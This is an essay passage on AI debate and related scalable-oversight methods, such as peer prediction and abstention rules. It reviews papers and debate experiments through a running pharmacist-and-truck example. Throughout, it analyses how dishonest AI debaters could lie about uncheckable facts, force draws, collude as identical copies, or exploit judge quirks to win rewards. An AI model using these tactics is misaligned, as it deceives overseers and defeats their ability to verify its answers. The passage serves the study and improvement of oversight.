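Some facts are never discovered, however. If the clinic uses every vial and keeps no record of how patients responded, nobody can check the forecast. A debater that can recognise such cases can lie in them without being caught, as it could about routes whose logs the carrier never releases. Suppose the laboratory later tested 1,000 of a model's forecasts, and all were honest. The pharmacist can be about 95% confident that the model lies in less than 0.3% of similar forecasts. She can't apply this figure to claims that no laboratory will test, because the sample contained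 none of them.

The scored facts may also differ in kind from the ones that matter. *Imitative Generalisation* (Barnes, 2021) describes a version of this problem in training. Developers can train a model only on questions whose answers people can supply or recognise. The model may learn to tell the truth or to say what a person would say. These two rules give the same answers throughout training and differ on exactly the questions where the model knows more than people do, so a perfect record doesn't show which rule the model learned.

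### Paying witnesses to predict each other

A judge can reward honest reports even about a fact that never comes to light, if at least two witnesses observed it separately. In the method economists call peer prediction, each witness earns more the better their report helps predict what another witness will report.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use a rule with three roles. A source makes a report, a target makes another, and an expert, who may know very little about the subject, predicts the target's report. The source's score is

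log P(target's report, given the source's report) − log P(target's report),

where the expert supplies both probabilities.

Suppose the driver and a co-driver each glanced at the truck's gauge once during the night and didn't discuss it. The light was poor, so each had an 80% chance of reading it correctly. Half of all trucks on this route get warm.

1. Before the driver reports, the expert gives a 50% chance that the co-driver will say "warm".
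2. The driver says "warm". The expert raises the chance to 68%, because the two agree if both are right (0.8 × 0.8 = 0.64) or both are wrong (0.2 × 0.2 = 0.04).
3. If the co-driver says "warm", the driver scores ln(0.68/0.50) = 0.31. If the co-driver says "cold", the driver scores ln(0.32/0.50) = −0.45.

A driver who saw a warm reading earns 0.07 points on average if he reports it. If he says "cold" instead, the co-driver will agree only 32% of the time, and the driver loses 0.21 points on average. So honesty is his best choice if the co-driver is honest, and nobody has to learn the truck's temperature.

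Giving a point for plain agreement would also work on this route, but not on one where 95% of trucks stay cold. A driver who saw a warm reading there would still expect the co-driver to say "cold" 70% of the time, so he would score higher by saying "cold" himself. The logarithmic rule gives him an average of +0.015 for "warm" and −0.011 for "cold", because it rewards him only for moving the expert's prediction in the right direction. Qiu and colleagues prove that, if everyone starts from the same beliefs, honest reporting is an equilibrium and no other equilibrium gives anyone a higher score. Other equilibria can give the same scores, such as one where the driver and the co-driver always say the opposite of what they saw and the expert knows it.

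### When the witnesses are identical

The example depends on the two glances being independent once the truck's temperature is fixed, so that the reports tend to match only because both tend to be true. Copies of one model that remember the same log don't meet this condition. Their reports always match, so the expert's estimate goes from 50% to 100% and each copy scores ln 2 = 0.69, about ten times the honest drivers' score, even if the memory is wrong. They could also ignore the truck and say "cold" whenever the batch number is even, and they would get the same score unless the expert noticed the pattern.

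In a debate the two reports contradict each other, and peer prediction then gives both debaters the same score. With the drivers' numbers, if Alice tells the pharmacist "cold" and Bob says "warm", each of them scores ln(0.32/0.50) = −0.45. The scores tie whenever the expert's probabilities are consistent, because each score equals the logarithm of P(both reports)/(P(one report) × P(the other)), which stays the same when the reports are swapped. Peer prediction therefore gives witnesses a reason to report honestly, but it doesn't help a judge choose between contradictory reports afterwards. Unlike debate, it also isn't zero-sum, so the debaters could gain by agreeing on a lie.

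*Self-Resolving Prediction Markets for Unverifiable Outcomes* (Srinivasan, Karger and Chen, 2023) applies a similar idea to a series of forecasters. Each one states a probability based on all the earlier forecasts and some private information. After every forecast the market closes with a fixed probability, for example 10%, so nobody knows who will be last. The final forecast is then treated as the truth, and forecasters are paid more the closer they moved the market towards it. The last few receive a flat fee instead, because the final forecaster has too little extra information to score them fairly.

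Suppose the market gives a 50% chance that the truck stayed cold, and Alice moves it to 80%. If the final forecast is 90%, she gains 0.9 × ln(0.8/0.5) + 0.1 × ln(0.2/0.5) = 0.33 points. If the final forecast is 20%, she loses 0.64. Srinivasan and colleagues prove that honesty is an equilibrium if the forecasters start with the same beliefs and their private information is independent given the truth. The final forecast is a good stand-in for the truth because it combines many separate pieces of information. If every forecaster is a copy of Alice, the later ones add no information, and the final forecast is the same as the first.

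*Mechanisms for belief elicitation without ground truth* (2024) classes this design as closer to peer prediction than to a market. It also warns that the simpler plan of running an ordinary prediction market and paying out on its final price would create a bubble, since traders would be betting only on each other's bets. Researchers once paid out this way in a market on whether scientific experiments would replicate, because the replications took much longer than planned. The market had predicted 75% of the outcomes correctly, but the traders had believed that the real results would decide their payments, so its accuracy is not evidence of how a market without results would do.

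### Trying these rules on language models

Qiu and colleagues tested their rule on about 37,000 questions, mostly from exams in subjects such as mathematics, science and law. The participants were four copies of an eight-billion-parameter model, one of them instructed to deceive, and the expert was a model with 135 million parameters. They first trained the larger model on 50,000 deceptive answers, which lowered its accuracy. It recovered most of that loss when they trained it to prefer answers with high peer-prediction scores, without using the correct answers. Training it on an ordinary AI judge's verdicts instead worked less well, even when the judge had seven billion parameters.

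This is encouraging for exam questions, but the truck is a harder case. Qiu and colleagues found that average scores correlated strongly with average accuracy in mathematics (0.80) and physics (0.75), but hardly at all in the humanities (0.02) and negatively in general knowledge (−0.56). In mathematics, a copy that reasons correctly can help the expert foresee where another copy will go wrong, but a bare fact provides no reasoning to use in this way.

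The results also depended on how many copies were lying. With a seven-billion-parameter expert, honest answers scored higher when one of the four copies was deceptive, but deceptive answers scored higher when two or three were. Results were better with a smaller expert. In a debate with assigned sides, half of the participants always defend the false answer. Qiu and colleagues' closest test to this paired two copies of the same model, one honest and one instructed to deceive. The honest copy scored higher on 44% to 81% of the questions, depending on the models. A consistent expert would give two contradictory answers the same score for how well each predicts the other, so the larger gaps probably come from quirks in how small models assign probabilities. Training on these gaps would then be unreliable, because a model could learn to exploit the quirks.

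*Mitigating LLM sycophancy with RL-based fine-tuning* (Mytsyk, Zhang and Krishnamurthy, 2026) applies a related rule, the Bayesian Truth Serum, to a single model. The model answers the same true-or-false question 64 times, and each time it also predicts what share of people would say "true". The rule rewards answers that are more common than the average prediction. If 40% of the samples say "true" and the average prediction was 25%, each "true" scores ln(0.40/0.25) = 0.47, plus a term for how accurate the prediction made with it was.

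Training with this reward reduced sycophancy, the tendency of models to tell users what they want to hear. On 100 test questions, the share of answers that changed when the user voiced an opinion fell from 23% to 4%, and accuracy under this pressure rose from 80% to 93%. The training used no correct answers.

As Mytsyk and colleagues explain, the reward tracks the model's own belief, which may be false. It also doesn't distinguish honesty from a policy of always saying the opposite, so they rely on starting with a model that is already mostly honest. The reward also depends on disagreement among the samples. If all 64 give the same answer and predict that everyone will, they all score zero. A model that is certain the truck got warm would therefore score zero whether it said "warm" 64 times or "cold" 64 times. The method suits questions on which the model is unsure and the user's opinion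 could decide its answer, but Alice is sure about the truck.

### Knowledge that no document records

So far, Alice has known a fact about one truck. AI systems also learn general patterns from millions of examples, such as which deliveries tend to go wrong, and these patterns often aren't written down anywhere. Alice couldn't cite a source for such a pattern even if the pharmacist had all her training data.

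One possible flaw that UK AISI lists in its case for debate is that some truths may be knowable only through heuristics learned from many examples, so a debater might have no step-by-step argument for them. UK AISI thinks this is especially plausible in AI research, where good taste in experiments is hard to defend by deduction. Even if such an argument exists, it may be too large for training to find.

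Barnes's proposal, imitative generalisation, is a way to pass this kind of knowledge on to people. In an interview with Filan (2021), she discussed it as an addition to debate. Her example is a set of labelled dog photographs in which every husky happens to stand on snow. The people who have to label new photographs don't know the breeds, and some of the new huskies stand on grass. An ordinary image classifier may learn that white pixels in the lower half mean "husky". Barnes would search for written instructions instead:

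1. A program proposes instructions, for example "a husky is a large, fluffy dog that looks quite like a wolf".
2. A model that imitates human judgement estimates how plausible people would find the instructions before seeing any photographs.
3. Another such model estimates how probable people would find the known labels if they followed the instructions.
4. The program looks for the instructions with the highest total, adding the logarithms from steps 2 and 3.
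5. People use the winning instructions to label the new photographs.

Suppose the rule about wolf-like dogs and the rule about white pixels explain the known labels equally well. If people find the first rule 1,000 times more plausible, it scores ln 1,000 ≈ 6.9 points higher, and they label the husky on grass correctly. The method uses human common sense to choose between rules that fit the data equally well, which is how it avoids the problem of scored cases that differ from the rest.

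Barnes calls the method "more of a research proposal than an algorithm". The instructions might be far too long for a person to read, and searching through long texts is difficult. She hopes that debate could help people find the relevant parts, in which case the judge would at least have a text to consult. A bigger obstacle is that it may be impossible to put the knowledge into words at any reasonable length. People's vision lets them fill in the gaps in a description of a dog, but they have no similar ability to help them with protein folding.

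Her alternative is to give people a neural network with notes on what its parts do, for example that one neuron detects dogs' ears. People could then use the network's perception without having to put it into words. But a note could be wrong and still fit the known photographs perfectly, as when a snow detector is labelled "husky". To catch that mistake, people would have to notice that the detector responds to snow and ignores ears, tails and fur.

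The method could help the pharmacist if Alice's knowledge were a pattern. Suppose Alice has never seen the truck's log, but has learned from a million deliveries how departure times, the weather and the type of truck predict a failure. She could write the pattern down, and the pharmacist could test it on old deliveries whose logs survive, then apply it to tonight's. Even if Alice couldn't write it down, the pharmacist could ask her to forecast 100 old deliveries and count how many she gets right. The pharmacist should collect the forecast for tonight's truck before anyone tells Alice which side to argue, because nobody else could tell if Alice misreported her hunch.

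If the pattern is that trucks like this one fail 30% of the time, the pharmacist has a better prior than the 5% she started with. She still doesn't know whether this truck failed. Alice may know, if she has also seen the log, but instructions learned from other deliveries don't contain a single reading from one night.

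## Can a debate end in "the judge cannot tell", and what does that cost?

So far the pharmacist has had to name a winner, but every default rule for choosing one lost soundness or completeness when nobody could check the truck. She could instead end the debate by saying that she can't tell, which researchers call abstention. Abstaining lets her avoid a verdict she has no grounds for, but it also changes the debaters' incentives.

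### Arguing that nobody can tell

Irving and colleagues didn't expect debate to settle every question, and they worried that the unsettled ones would produce misleading answers that look just like good ones. They therefore want the judge to reward a debater for admitting ignorance, but only if the debater successfully argues that the ignorance is justified. Without this condition, a debater could plead ignorance about anything and debate would be useless. In the holiday example, Alice might argue that Bali and Alaska are too different to compare. Bob would then have to name an advantage of Bali that Alice can't match with an advantage of Alaska that can't be compared with it.

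They also give the example of a game in which two players take turns, one wanting a high final score and the other a low one. The debate is about whether the score under best play is 4 or less, and it can cover only two moves.

- In one game, some lines of play last three moves, but the low player can always end the game at 4 or 2 before that. This proves that the score is 4 or less, so a plea of ignorance fails.
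- In another game, the high player opens with a move that allows two replies. One ends the game at 10, which is too high, and the other leads to a third move that the debate has no room for. The score under best play is 5. Two moves can't show that, but they do show that the low player can't prove a score of 4 or less.

The same idea works at a larger scale. If Alice says a game will take too long to resolve in a 100-move debate, they play it, with Bob trying to win quickly and Alice trying to delay. If Bob hasn't won after 100 moves, her claim was justified.

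The judge can check these pleas by counting moves. In the truck example, the pharmacist can partly check the plea too. If Alice says that the pharmacist cannot find out the temperature, Bob can refute her by producing a log. An honest debater can therefore defend "you can't tell" without any evidence about the truck, as long as the pharmacist accepts the plea unless someone refutes it.

Irving and colleagues acknowledge that it is hard to decide how readily judges should accept claims of ignorance. If judges accept them too easily, the best strategy is to argue that nobody can ever know anything. Developers would notice this, because too many debates would end that way. They might not notice the opposite failure, where Alice should admit ignorance but doesn't, and Bob can't win by pointing it out.

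### Forcing a draw

Suppose a win earns 1 point, a draw half a point and a loss nothing. Alice has to argue that a vaccine batch is safe, Bob has to argue that it isn't, and a pharmacist is the judge. The batch has expired, and Bob shows the pharmacist the date on the vial. Alice replies that the manufacturer has unpublished data showing that this lot keeps for another year. The pharmacist can't look at the data or rule out that they exist. If she calls a draw, Alice gets half a point for a debate she would otherwise have lost.

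If a lying debater has a chance *x* of winning on points the judge can check, and *x* is less than one half, she gains by moving the dispute to an uncheckable point, where each debater's expected score is one half. The honest debater's expected score then falls from 1 − *x* to one half. A judge who is better at checking makes *x* smaller, which gives the liar a stronger reason to move the dispute.

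A mild version of this tactic appears in a transcript from *Debate Training Reduces Reward Hacking in RLAIF*. Bob had to criticise Alice's correct solution to a mathematics problem. He told the judge to focus on one derivative, without saying what was wrong with it. The judge votes eight times, and each debater's reward is its share of the votes, so Bob would earn one half if the votes split evenly. Alice used her next turn to defend the step, and the judge sided with her. But the judge could check the derivative for itself, which it couldn't have done if the dispute had been about unpublished data.

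The vaccine example shows that draws can remove much of a debate's value. Suppose that of 1,000 deliveries, 100 have a flaw that the pharmacist can check, 45 have no such flaw but got warm in the truck, and 855 are good. Bob wins the 100 debates about checkable flaws. In the other 900, he argues that the batch got warm in the truck, and the pharmacist can't tell whether it did. Every verdict she gives is correct, but she gives only 100, and all of them are "unsafe".

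After a draw, the clinic still has to do something with the 900 batches. If it uses them, people get 45 spoiled ones, as they would if the pharmacist believed Alice. If it throws them away, it wastes 855 good ones, as it would if she rejected every unproved claim. The draw only leaves the choice between these defaults to whoever acts next. It helps if there is a third option, such as a laboratory test that settles whether a batch is spoiled. Suppose wasting a good batch is a loss of one unit and using a spoiled one is still 30 times as bad. Using all 900 batches then loses 1,350 units, and discarding them loses 855. Testing them all, at a fifth of a unit per batch, loses 180.

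In those 900 cases, "cannot tell" is the right answer, because the pharmacist doesn't know enough to decide. She did know enough with the expired batch, but Alice talked her out of deciding by making a claim the pharmacist couldn't check.

### Making draws less attractive

One remedy is to lower the reward for a draw. In the table below, the liar has a 10% chance of winning if the dispute stays on checkable points. In the last row, the judge would end up 90% sure that the honest debater is right.

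| What a draw pays each debater | Liar stays on checkable points | Liar forces a draw | Honest debater after a forced draw |
|---|---|---|---|
| One half | 0.10 | 0.50 | 0.50 |
| 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| Nothing | 0.10 | 0 | 0 |
| The logarithm of the judge's probability | −3.32 | −1 | −1 |

The logarithmic rule comes from *Debate Helps Supervise Unreliable Experts* (Michael, Mahdi and colleagues, 2023), which used it to rank human debaters. Each debater's score was the base-2 logarithm of the judge's final probability for that debater's answer. The two scores add up to −2 at 50–50 and −3.47 at 90–10. The total is highest at 50–50, so a single model that plays both sides could earn the most by keeping the judge undecided.

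Giving both debaters zero points for a draw removes the liar's reason to force one, but it also penalises the debaters in the truck case, where a draw is the honest result. A coin toss would earn each of them half a point on average, so both gain if the pharmacist comes to believe that some weak clue settles the matter. The game is no longer zero-sum, and the debaters have a reason to cooperate in misleading her.

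The designers could keep the total at 1 by giving Alice *a* and Bob 1 − *a* for a draw, but then one of them always gets at least half a point from a draw. With *a* = 0.1, Alice has no reason to invent unpublished data, but Bob can get 0.9 by steering the debate about any good batch to the truck. The debaters' incentives are the same as under a default rule where the pharmacist sides with Alice 10% of the time.

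A burden of proof works better against invented data. Under this rule, a debater who introduces a fact the judge can't check has to support it, or the judge ignores it. Alice then loses the debate about the expired batch. The judges in the experiment by Michael and colleagues could apply a similar rule informally, because they wrote to the debaters after each round and could tell them what they had to show. But like any rule that rejects unproved claims, it can hurt an honest debater. For example, the date on the vial might really be a misprint, as the manufacturer said in an unrecorded phone call. The pharmacist would also still have to decide in advance who has to prove what about the truck.

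Designers can also ban a whole class of claims in advance, such as appeals to unpublished data. The ban on unproved advanced theorems in mathematics debates is an example. Debaters know the rule before they start, so an honest debater can look for an argument that obeys it. However, a ban on claims about unrecorded events would leave Alice with no way to argue that a good batch is good.

The forced draw can also disappear if debaters may answer "the judge cannot tell" at the start. In the original design, debaters choose their own answers and lose if they switch. If the pharmacist accepts "safe" or "unsafe" only with enough evidence, and otherwise prefers "cannot tell", a debater who answers "cannot tell" can beat one who gives an unsupported answer.

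- If the batch has expired, a debater who opens with "cannot tell" loses to one who says "unsafe" and shows the date.
- If only the truck is in doubt, "cannot tell" beats both of the other answers, so both debaters give it and get half a point each.

A debater who opened with "safe" can't later claim ignorance, so it gains nothing by making the issue less clear. This assumes that the debaters can find the decisive evidence and that the judge recognises it. Holding debaters to their opening answers also removes their reason to reveal what they know about the truck. Developers can't use this rule if they assign the sides, as experimenters often do.

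### Evidence and confidence in Bowman's design

The evidence requirement is central to the version of debate that Sam Bowman has pursued with colleagues at New York University and the AI company Anthropic. As Bowman (2023), in *Adversarial Scalable Oversight for Truthfulness*, explained, he cares more about trusting the answers he gets than about getting an answer to every question. The design has four main rules:

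1. The question has two possible answers, and each AI debater has to argue for one of them.
2. A debater has to back up any contingent claim, meaning one that depends on how the world happens to be, with evidence such as a link to a scientific paper or code that the judge can run.
3. The debaters' rewards follow the judge's stated confidence. If she is 75% sure of answer A, its debater gets a small reward and the other gets a small penalty.
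4. The judge should be highly confident only if she has a fully satisfactory reason to believe the answer. If one debater argued much better but left some of her questions open, she can still say 50–50.

The evidence rule handles the expired batch as a burden of proof would. The confidence rule handles the truck by stopping the pharmacist from treating good debating as evidence.

Irving and colleagues suggested a similar graded score, from −1 to 1, for another reason. If only a win counts, a debater who is behind will gamble, like a losing Go player who starts a large fight, and a lie may be the best gamble. With a graded score, a debater has no reason to take a gamble that lowers its average score. But a losing debater still gains by forcing a draw, because its score rises from −0.8 when the judge is 90% against it to 0 when the judge is at 50–50.

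A judge who can't tell which debater is right should keep the probability she started with, which isn't always 50%. In the debates that Michael and colleagues ran, the questions were about unfamiliar stories, so the judge's initial probability was between 45% and 55% in 91% of debates. The pharmacist starts at 95%, and she should stay there if neither debater shows her any evidence. Michael and colleagues scored their judges by the logarithm of the probability they gave to the right answer, minus 0.05 for each extra round. Under that rule, the pharmacist loses 0.29 points on average by saying 95% and 1 point by saying 50%.

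But if she says 95%, Alice earns a high reward without having made a case. The pharmacist therefore needs to report both how likely it is that the truck stayed cold and whether the debate gave her any reason to think so. Carro and colleagues make a related point about experiments, that unless researchers record what judges believe beforehand, they can't tell whether a correct verdict came from the debate or from what the judge already knew.

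The option to say 50–50 hasn't made judges as reliable as Bowman wants. In tests with human debaters, even after months of practice, the judges confidently chose the wrong answer to 6% or 7% of the questions, and he sees no easy way to lower this. He also accepts that his approach fails if even the simplest argument for the right answer is too complex for any judge. When an audience member asked what happens if both AI systems are confidently wrong, Bowman answered that the judge has to verify the sources and the logic herself, and that a successful case will often be close to a proof. This makes debates long and expensive, so he imagines a small group of highly trained judges using them as a last resort, for example to verify that a system is safe.

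### No answer in the 2025 safety case

A safety case is a structured argument, backed by evidence, that a system is safe in a particular use. The one based on debate that UK AISI sketched in 2025, by Marie Buhl, Jacob Pfau, Benjamin Hilton and Geoffrey Irving, concerns an AI agent that does research inside an AI company. Developers send questions to an offline data centre, where the agent works for perhaps 12 hours and returns something like a research paper. They then reset the data centre. The argument has four steps:

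1. Training has taught the agent to play the debate game about as well as possible.
2. An agent that plays this well is wrong in at most a small fraction of cases.
3. Continued training during use keeps the error rate below a limit ε.
4. With an error rate of ε, the agent can't do unacceptable damage.

The second step assumes good human input, which means that judges reward correct answers reliably enough on the questions they face. Buhl and her co-authors expect random mistakes to average out over training, so they worry only about systematic ones. These can arise because people are wrong about the world or because the model that stands in for them misrepresents their judgements. They would test human judgement on subjects with known answers, such as mathematics, but they note that the results may not carry over to subjects where nobody can check the answers. They also don't know how low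 the systematic error has to be. Carro and colleagues found that people corrected their judgements through debate but weaker AI models didn't, which is a reason for caution about simulated judges.

A pharmacist who always says "cold" is an example of bad human input. The research agent could create the same problem by reporting the result of an experiment that nobody can inspect because the reset deleted its records. Faked data is one form of sabotage the paper aims to prevent. Developers can avoid this case by keeping the logs or repeating the experiment.

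One proposal for improving human input lets debaters block certain types of claims on which people are likely to be systematically wrong. It doesn't specify who wins when a debater blocks the claim that would decide the debate. If the result is a draw, every losing debater will want to block. *Dodging systematic human errors in scalable oversight* (Irving, 2025) caps how often Bob may overrule the judge, but the cap is meant for mistakes in unknown places, and the paper leaves mistakes in known places to other methods. Uncheckable facts are usually in known places. The pharmacist, for example, knows that she has no log. A developer could therefore exclude claims about such facts by a fixed rule before the debate starts, instead of letting the debaters choose what to block.

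The authors also expect prover-estimator debate, which needs stable arguments, to return no answer to an unstable question. They therefore consider the protocol safe for all questions but useful only for stable ones, and not very useful overall if many of the relevant questions are unstable.

This protection covers fragile arguments but not missing facts. As in the example of the 66 studies, a stable argument can still contain enough uncheckable claims to hide all of Alice's lies, and the protocol then returns a wrong answer. "Safe" also means only that the system didn't give a false answer. A company can usually wait for a research result, but waiting may harm patients at a clinic.

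### What happens to the error rate

Allowing the judge to abstain can lower the overall error rate while making the remaining answers less reliable. Suppose a system answers 1,000 questions and gets 20 wrong. The developers then allow draws, and dishonest debaters turn 790 of the correct answers into draws. Only 10 of the wrong answers become draws, because the judge is confidently mistaken about the others. The system now gets 1% of all questions wrong, down from 2%, but 5% of the 200 answers it still gives are wrong.

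| | Without draws | With draws |
|---|---|---|
| Questions answered | 1,000 | 200 |
| Wrong answers | 20 | 10 |
| Wrong answers as a share of all questions | 2% | 1% |
| Wrong answers as a share of answers given | 2% | 5% |

A researcher who relies on an answer has a 5% chance of relying on a wrong one. The fourth step of the safety case depends on how many harmful actions the agent can take before anybody corrects it, so 10 wrong answers are better than 20. But if the company still needs 1,000 answers, it will have to ask 5,000 questions, and 50 of the answers will be wrong. To judge whether the agent is safe, the developers need to know the error rate on answered questions, the share of questions that get an answer, and how many questions they plan to ask.

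One proposal is to check the agent's final paper more strictly, by running several debates about it and using it only if it passes them all. If a good paper passes each debate 90% of the time, and the debates are independent, it passes five in a row 59% of the time. A false paper that passes each one 20% of the time passes all five about once in 3,000 attempts. But these figures don't apply when a paper depends on a claim that nobody can check. If the judges believe such claims by default, a false paper that depends on one passes every time. If they treat "cannot tell" as a failure, a dishonest critic can get any good paper that depends on one rejected.

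Buhl and her co-authors say that the argument isn't strong with current techniques. They limit it to low-stakes settings, where only many bad actions together could do serious harm, and to research questions on which they expect people to be less biased. Three of them later became less optimistic about this. In *Automated Alignment is Harder Than You Think*, they and Aleksandr Bowkis argue that AI safety research involves many tasks that lack clear criteria and on which human judgement is systematically flawed. They warn that AI agents could produce convincing but badly misleading safety assessments even without trying to sabotage anything. Ending debates on all these tasks without a verdict would avoid that danger, but developers would then have to judge for themselves many of the questions they most need help with.

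## What have experiments found when the judge cannot see the facts?

Most experiments on debate in ordinary language give the debaters a text that the judge can't read, as if Alice and Bob both had the truck's log and the pharmacist saw only the lines they copied out for her. In nearly all these experiments, a computer confirms that the copied lines are in the text. These experiments therefore test debate with hard evidence, as Irving and colleagues did with handwritten digits.

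### A story that only the debaters have read

Experiments usually take their questions from QuALITY, a collection of multiple-choice questions about long texts. Researchers mostly use its science-fiction stories, which are about 28,000 characters long and obscure enough that judges can rarely answer from memory. They keep only questions that most readers got wrong after 45 seconds with the story but every reader got right with unlimited time. One debater defends the right answer, and the other the most tempting wrong one.

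In the first experiments, debates of one or two turns between people didn't make judges significantly more accurate, according to *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs*. Michael and colleagues then got a positive result in 2023 with 19 people who took turns as debaters and judges, 12 of them from New York University's debate team. A debater could write 750 characters per turn, including up to 250 characters of quotation, which the software highlighted so that the judge knew it was word for word. The judge could ask questions and decided when to end the debate.

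The researchers compared debate with "consultancy", in which the judge questions a single adviser who argues for the wrong answer half the time. Judges were right in 84% of 154 debates and 74% of 96 consultancies. The comparison wasn't perfectly controlled, because the researchers added consultancy partway through the study and the mix of participants changed. When GPT-4 replaced the human debaters, debate did no better than consultancy. GPT-4 quoted about a third as much new text per round as the human debaters did, and it often repeated itself.

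In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers* (2024), Khan, Hughes and colleagues got better results from AI debaters by choosing their arguments more carefully. For each turn, GPT-4 Turbo wrote 16 arguments, and a model that hadn't read the story picked the one it rated most persuasive. The debates lasted three rounds. The judges were language models and 21 people, who gave 953 verdicts on 47 questions in the main test.

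| Debaters | Judges | Judge alone | One adviser | Debate | Judge with the story |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| People | People | about 50% | 74% | 84% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 | People | about 50% | 80% | 78% | about 92.5% (estimate) |
| GPT-4 Turbo | People | 60% | 78% | 88% | at least 89% |
| GPT-4 Turbo | Language model | 48% | 54% | 76% | 92.5% |

The first two rows come from Michael and colleagues, whose judges started out almost undecided, and the last two from Khan and colleagues. People who read a debate did about as well as people who read the whole story. Debaters were more persuasive when they argued for the right answer, and this advantage grew with their skill, so better debaters made the judge more accurate. But selecting better advisers made the judge less accurate, because it improved those arguing for wrong answers more than those arguing for right ones.

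*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* extended the design to two more sets of questions with hidden texts. Gemini 1.5 Pro debated, and four models of different strengths judged. Debate again beat consultancy, and three of the four judges did better with a debate than with no help. The weakest, Gemma 7B, did no better with a debate than alone. All four were most accurate when they could read the text, so debate helped only because the researchers had hidden it.

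### What a checked quotation proves

In the experiments by Khan and colleagues, software looks for an exact match for each quotation in the story, ignoring punctuation and capitalization. It labels the quotation as verified or unverified, and the judge is told to trust only verified ones.

A verified quotation can still mislead. Suppose the story contains the sentence "Nobody believed that he had sealed the hatch." A debater can quote only "he had sealed the hatch" and have it marked as verified. Because the check ignores punctuation, a debater could also present a question from the story as a statement. But the opponent has read the same story and can quote the rest of the sentence. A judge who believes that both debaters will use their evidence well can therefore rely on these quotations.

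Khan and colleagues tested how much the quotations matter by running debates in three versions, with GPT-4 Turbo as debater and judge:

- In one version, the debaters could only quote the story.
- In another, they could only argue in their own words.
- In the standard version, they could do both.

The judge was most accurate with quotations alone and least accurate with arguments alone. Khan and colleagues explain that without quotations, the debater with the wrong answer can lie more easily. Adding arguments to the quotations lowered accuracy, which is a problem for a method that relies on argument. *On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* suggests that the quotation check accounts for most of the accuracy, and cautions that people supervising much stronger AI systems may not have such a check.

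The version with arguments alone comes closest to the dispute about the truck, because the judge knows only what the debaters say happened. The proof about the hidden coin assumes a perfect liar, but GPT-4 Turbo's developers had trained it to be honest, and models of that generation often conceded when they had to defend a false answer. The experiment therefore probably understates how badly judges could do.

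### What judges do with unquoted claims

Human judges in these experiments mostly relied on the quotations, as 13 of 16 reported in a survey by Khan and colleagues. The model judges were less careful and sometimes accepted unverified quotations despite instructions not to.

Human judges still accept many claims without a quotation. In the human debates, the two debaters together quoted about 360 characters of new text per round, while a single adviser with the same total space quoted about 400. Michael and colleagues suggest that judges have little reason to trust an adviser and so demand evidence, whereas in a debate a claim gains credibility when the opponent fails to refute it. As in the one-pixel game, trusting an unrefuted claim is sound only when the opponent could have shown contrary evidence, which Bob can't do in the truck example.

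Judges also usually ruled against a debater whose opponent had caught them in an obvious lie, though Michael and colleagues had told judges only to find the right answer. A few debaters arguing for the correct answer lost this way. Some had misread the story, and at least one lied on purpose, thinking it would help.

Human judges often picked the wrong answer because the honest debater chose poor quotations, a fault Khan and colleagues found in 67% of the debates that judges got wrong. They say that the story often contained a line that would have settled the question, which a stronger debater would presumably find. But in 26% of the wrong verdicts the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations at all, and in 14% it depended on large inferences beyond the text. (A verdict could have several faults.) Judges got 12% of debates wrong, so about 3% of all debates ended in a wrong verdict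 where the right answer was hard to demonstrate with quotations. In these debates the honest debater, much like Alice, knew the answer but had little or no evidence to quote.

Such cases are rare in these experiments because both teams left out questions that a reader could answer from a sentence or two. One quotation would have settled those questions, so leaving them out was sensible for a test of debate with quotations. But it also removed the questions most like the one about the truck's temperature at two in the morning. A false answer about why a character betrayed his friend has to fit many other events in the plot, while a false answer about the colour of a door may not have to fit anything else. Without quotations, the question about the door may therefore be the hardest to judge.

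### Debates about answers the judge can test

Debate is meant to help not only judges who can't see a text but also judges who are less skilled than the debaters, though the results for skill are weaker. Khan and colleagues had GPT-4 debate general-knowledge questions and Claude 2, a weaker model, judge the debates. Claude 2 did no better than when it answered on its own. When GPT-4 both debated and judged, debate beat simpler methods on only one of ten sets of questions.

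*On scalable oversight with weak LLMs judging strong LLMs* also covers mathematics, science and logic questions with no hidden text. Debate helped GPT-3.5 somewhat as a judge, made no significant difference to Gemini 1.0 Pro, and made Gemini 1.5 Pro, which was judging copies of itself, less accurate than when it answered alone. The researchers read 24 of Gemini 1.5 Pro's mistakes. On a set of logic puzzles, the judge's faulty reasoning caused 11 of 12 errors, often after the honest debater had pointed out the flaw. On questions designed to attract common misconceptions, half of the 12 errors came from ambiguous questions. One of the 12 came from a dispute that the judge couldn't have settled without verified outside information.

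*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (Elasky, Nakasako and Goyal, 2026) explains some of this variation. It tested debate on programming problems and ARC-AGI-2, a set of visual logic puzzles. The judge saw the whole problem and a stronger model's answer, and had to say whether the answer was correct. In debate, a second copy of the stronger model, the critic, first said whether it agreed. Neither copy had to defend a position it had judged false, which makes this a fairer comparison than one with an adviser who must argue for the wrong answer half the time.

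They scored the judges by macro-F1, which averages performance on correct and incorrect answers, so that a judge who approves everything scores badly.

| Task | Debaters | Judge | Debater solves alone | Judge solves alone | Change in score from adding a critic |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Programming | Qwen3.5-122B | Qwen3.5-35B | 73.7% | 65.2% | +14.0 points |
| Programming | gpt-oss-120B | gpt-oss-20B | 67.7% | 59.0% | +1.4 points |
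| Programming | Qwen3.5-35B | Qwen3-4B | 65.2% | 52.0% | −0.2 points |
| Puzzles | Gemini 3.1 Pro | Gemini 3 Flash | 62.5% | 12.5% | +14.0 points |
| Puzzles | Opus 4.6 | Opus 4.5 | 60.5% | 28.8% | +15.7 points |

The three large gains are statistically significant and the two small changes are not. Where debate helped, it did so mainly by making judges approve wrong answers less often, by 7 to 10 percentage points. In training, this kind of correction matters more, because approving a wrong answer teaches the model that flawed work is acceptable.

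Elasky and colleagues found that for debate to help, the critic had to be better than the judge at telling right answers from wrong ones, and the judge had to check the critic's objections. For example, if a critic gave an input on which a program fails, a good judge worked through that input. In the two pairings where debate didn't help, the judges checked much less once a critic had spoken, and summarised the disagreement as if weighing two witnesses. This pattern is plausible but needs more testing, because there were only five pairings.

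The pharmacist can't meet the second condition when the dispute is about the truck, so, like the unsuccessful judges, she can only weigh Alice's and Bob's statements as testimony.

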